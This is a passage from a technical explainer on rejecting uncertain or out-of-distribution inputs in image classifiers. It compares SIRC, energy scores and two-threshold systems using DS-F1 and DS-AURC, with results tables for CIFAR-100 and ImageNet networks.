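Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024) tested SIRC on a CIFAR-100 network in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Half of their test images were OOD, and they penalised accepting an OOD image three times as heavily as accepting an error. Energy and SIRC with the residual both beat MSP on all five OOD sets in their main comparison, and SIRC beat energy on three. Energy's success fits the worked example, in which energy is favoured when OOD inputs are common and heavily penalised.

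Narasimhan and colleagues also showed that SIRC's formula isn't the ideal one. The expected loss from accepting an input has one part for a possible error and another for possible novelty, so the best rule adds them. It rejects an input x when

β × (chance that the answer is wrong) + (1 − β) × ((1 − π)/π) × p_out(x)/p_in(x)

is above a threshold. SIRC multiplies instead, which causes trouble when the network is completely certain. If MSP is 1, the doubt is 0, and multiplying it by any number still gives 0. SIRC then accepts the input however strange its features are. Rounding MSP up to 1 makes this more likely.

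*SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa) derives the same additive form and also finds that SIRC is not optimal, though it performs very well in practice. The paper proves that no method trained only on ID data is guaranteed to come close to the best rule for every kind of OOD input. An engineer must either assume something about the novel inputs or collect unlabelled examples from the inputs the system receives in deployment.

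### Using two thresholds

In their March 2026 paper, Li and colleagues keep the two scores separate. The system accepts an input's label only if the input passes one threshold on an OOD score and another on an ID score, normally MSP. As in SIRC, an unusual feature score can make the system reject an input, but here the change is abrupt, because the feature score makes no difference above the OOD threshold.

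They propose two measures for such a system. The first, DS-F1, is based on the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted inputs that are correct) with recall (here, the share of all ID inputs that the system accepts and labels correctly). With these definitions,

F1 = 2 × correct inputs accepted / (all inputs accepted + all ID inputs).

DS-F1 is the highest F1 that any pair of thresholds achieves. For the eight pictures sent to the ape-and-bear classifier, the best F1 with MSP alone is 67%, reached for example by accepting six pictures, four of them classified correctly. If a second score rejected only the meerkat from those six, F1 would rise to 8/11, or 73%.

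The second measure, DS-AURC, extends AURC. Many pairs of thresholds can accept the same share of ID inputs, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level of coverage and averages those risks. Errors and OOD inputs count equally.

Adding a second score cannot make either measure worse, because an engineer can set its threshold so low that every input passes, which leaves the original system unchanged. The best pair of thresholds is therefore always at least as good as the best single threshold, even if the second score is random. A lower DS-AURC is thus not evidence that two scores are better. That judgment depends on how large the gain is and whether it holds on new data.

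This table gives DS-AURC, multiplied by 1,000, when MSP is the ID score. The ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-100 and DeiT-B on ImageNet.

| Added OOD score | ResNet-18, near | ResNet-18, far | DeiT-B, near | DeiT-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 202 | 368 | 241 | 98 |
| Energy | 198 | 342 | 241 | 98 |
| ReAct | 200 | 331 | 239 | 93 |
| ViM | 198 | 321 | 232 | 82 |
| GRAM | 201 | 313 | 241 | 97 |
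| Mahalanobis | 202 | 355 | 226 | 77 |

Li and colleagues conclude that adding an OOD score helps a lot with far OOD images but only marginally with near ones. The ResNet-18 results fit this well, with GRAM lowering DS-AURC by 15% on far images and by less than 1% on near ones. The contrast is weaker on DeiT-B, where Mahalanobis distance lowers DS-AURC by 21% on far images and 6% on near ones. On DINOv3, a newer and more accurate transformer, adding ReAct raised DS-F1 by 1.4 points with near images and by just under 1 point with far ones. The conclusion may therefore apply mainly to older or smaller networks, whose features separate similar classes less well.

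Choosing thresholds in advance is a harder test. Li and colleagues chose thresholds on held-out CIFAR-100 images mixed with CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to CIFAR-100 test images mixed with handwritten digits. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Scores used | Thresholds chosen in advance | Best thresholds for the test images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

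When the thresholds are fixed in advance, the two-score system still beats ReAct by 1.1 points and MSP by 1.6. This is better evidence for using two scores than the guaranteed improvement is, though it comes from one combination of datasets. Knowing the right thresholds would have improved the two-score system by much more, 5.9 points. The best MSP threshold was 0.93 on the first mixture and 0.37 on the second.

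A single combined score, such as SIRC, is easier to set up than two separate thresholds. An engineer can use labelled ID images to find the SIRC threshold that accepts 95% of correct answers. With two thresholds, many pairs also accept 95%, and the engineer can't tell from ID images which pair will reject the most OOD inputs.

Li and colleagues also swapped the two scores, using ViM as the ID score and MSP as the OOD score, and report that DS-F1 on the near mixture fell from about 67% to 47%. The order shouldn't matter under their definition, because an input has to pass both thresholds either way. The drop probably reflects an error in that experiment, so it is weak evidence about ViM.

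They also tested SIRC as a single score, with mixed results. On the ResNet-18, SIRC with the residual lowered AURC from 203 to 199 with near images and from 368 to 355 with far ones. On DeiT-B, it raised AURC from 241 to 245 with near images and from 98 to 103 with far ones. An engineer should therefore check that a second score helps on their network before adding it.

Retraining can help as much as adding a second score. Li and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 with a recipe called SURE+, which uses blended and distorted pictures, searches for flat minima and averages the weights. With MSP alone, this network had a DS-AURC of 173 with near images and 314 with far ones. Adding a second score to the ordinary network gave at best 196 with near images and 313 with far ones, so retraining did much better on near images and about equally well on far ones. Part of the improvement came from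 accuracy rising from 77.3% to 81.7%, which left fewer errors to catch.
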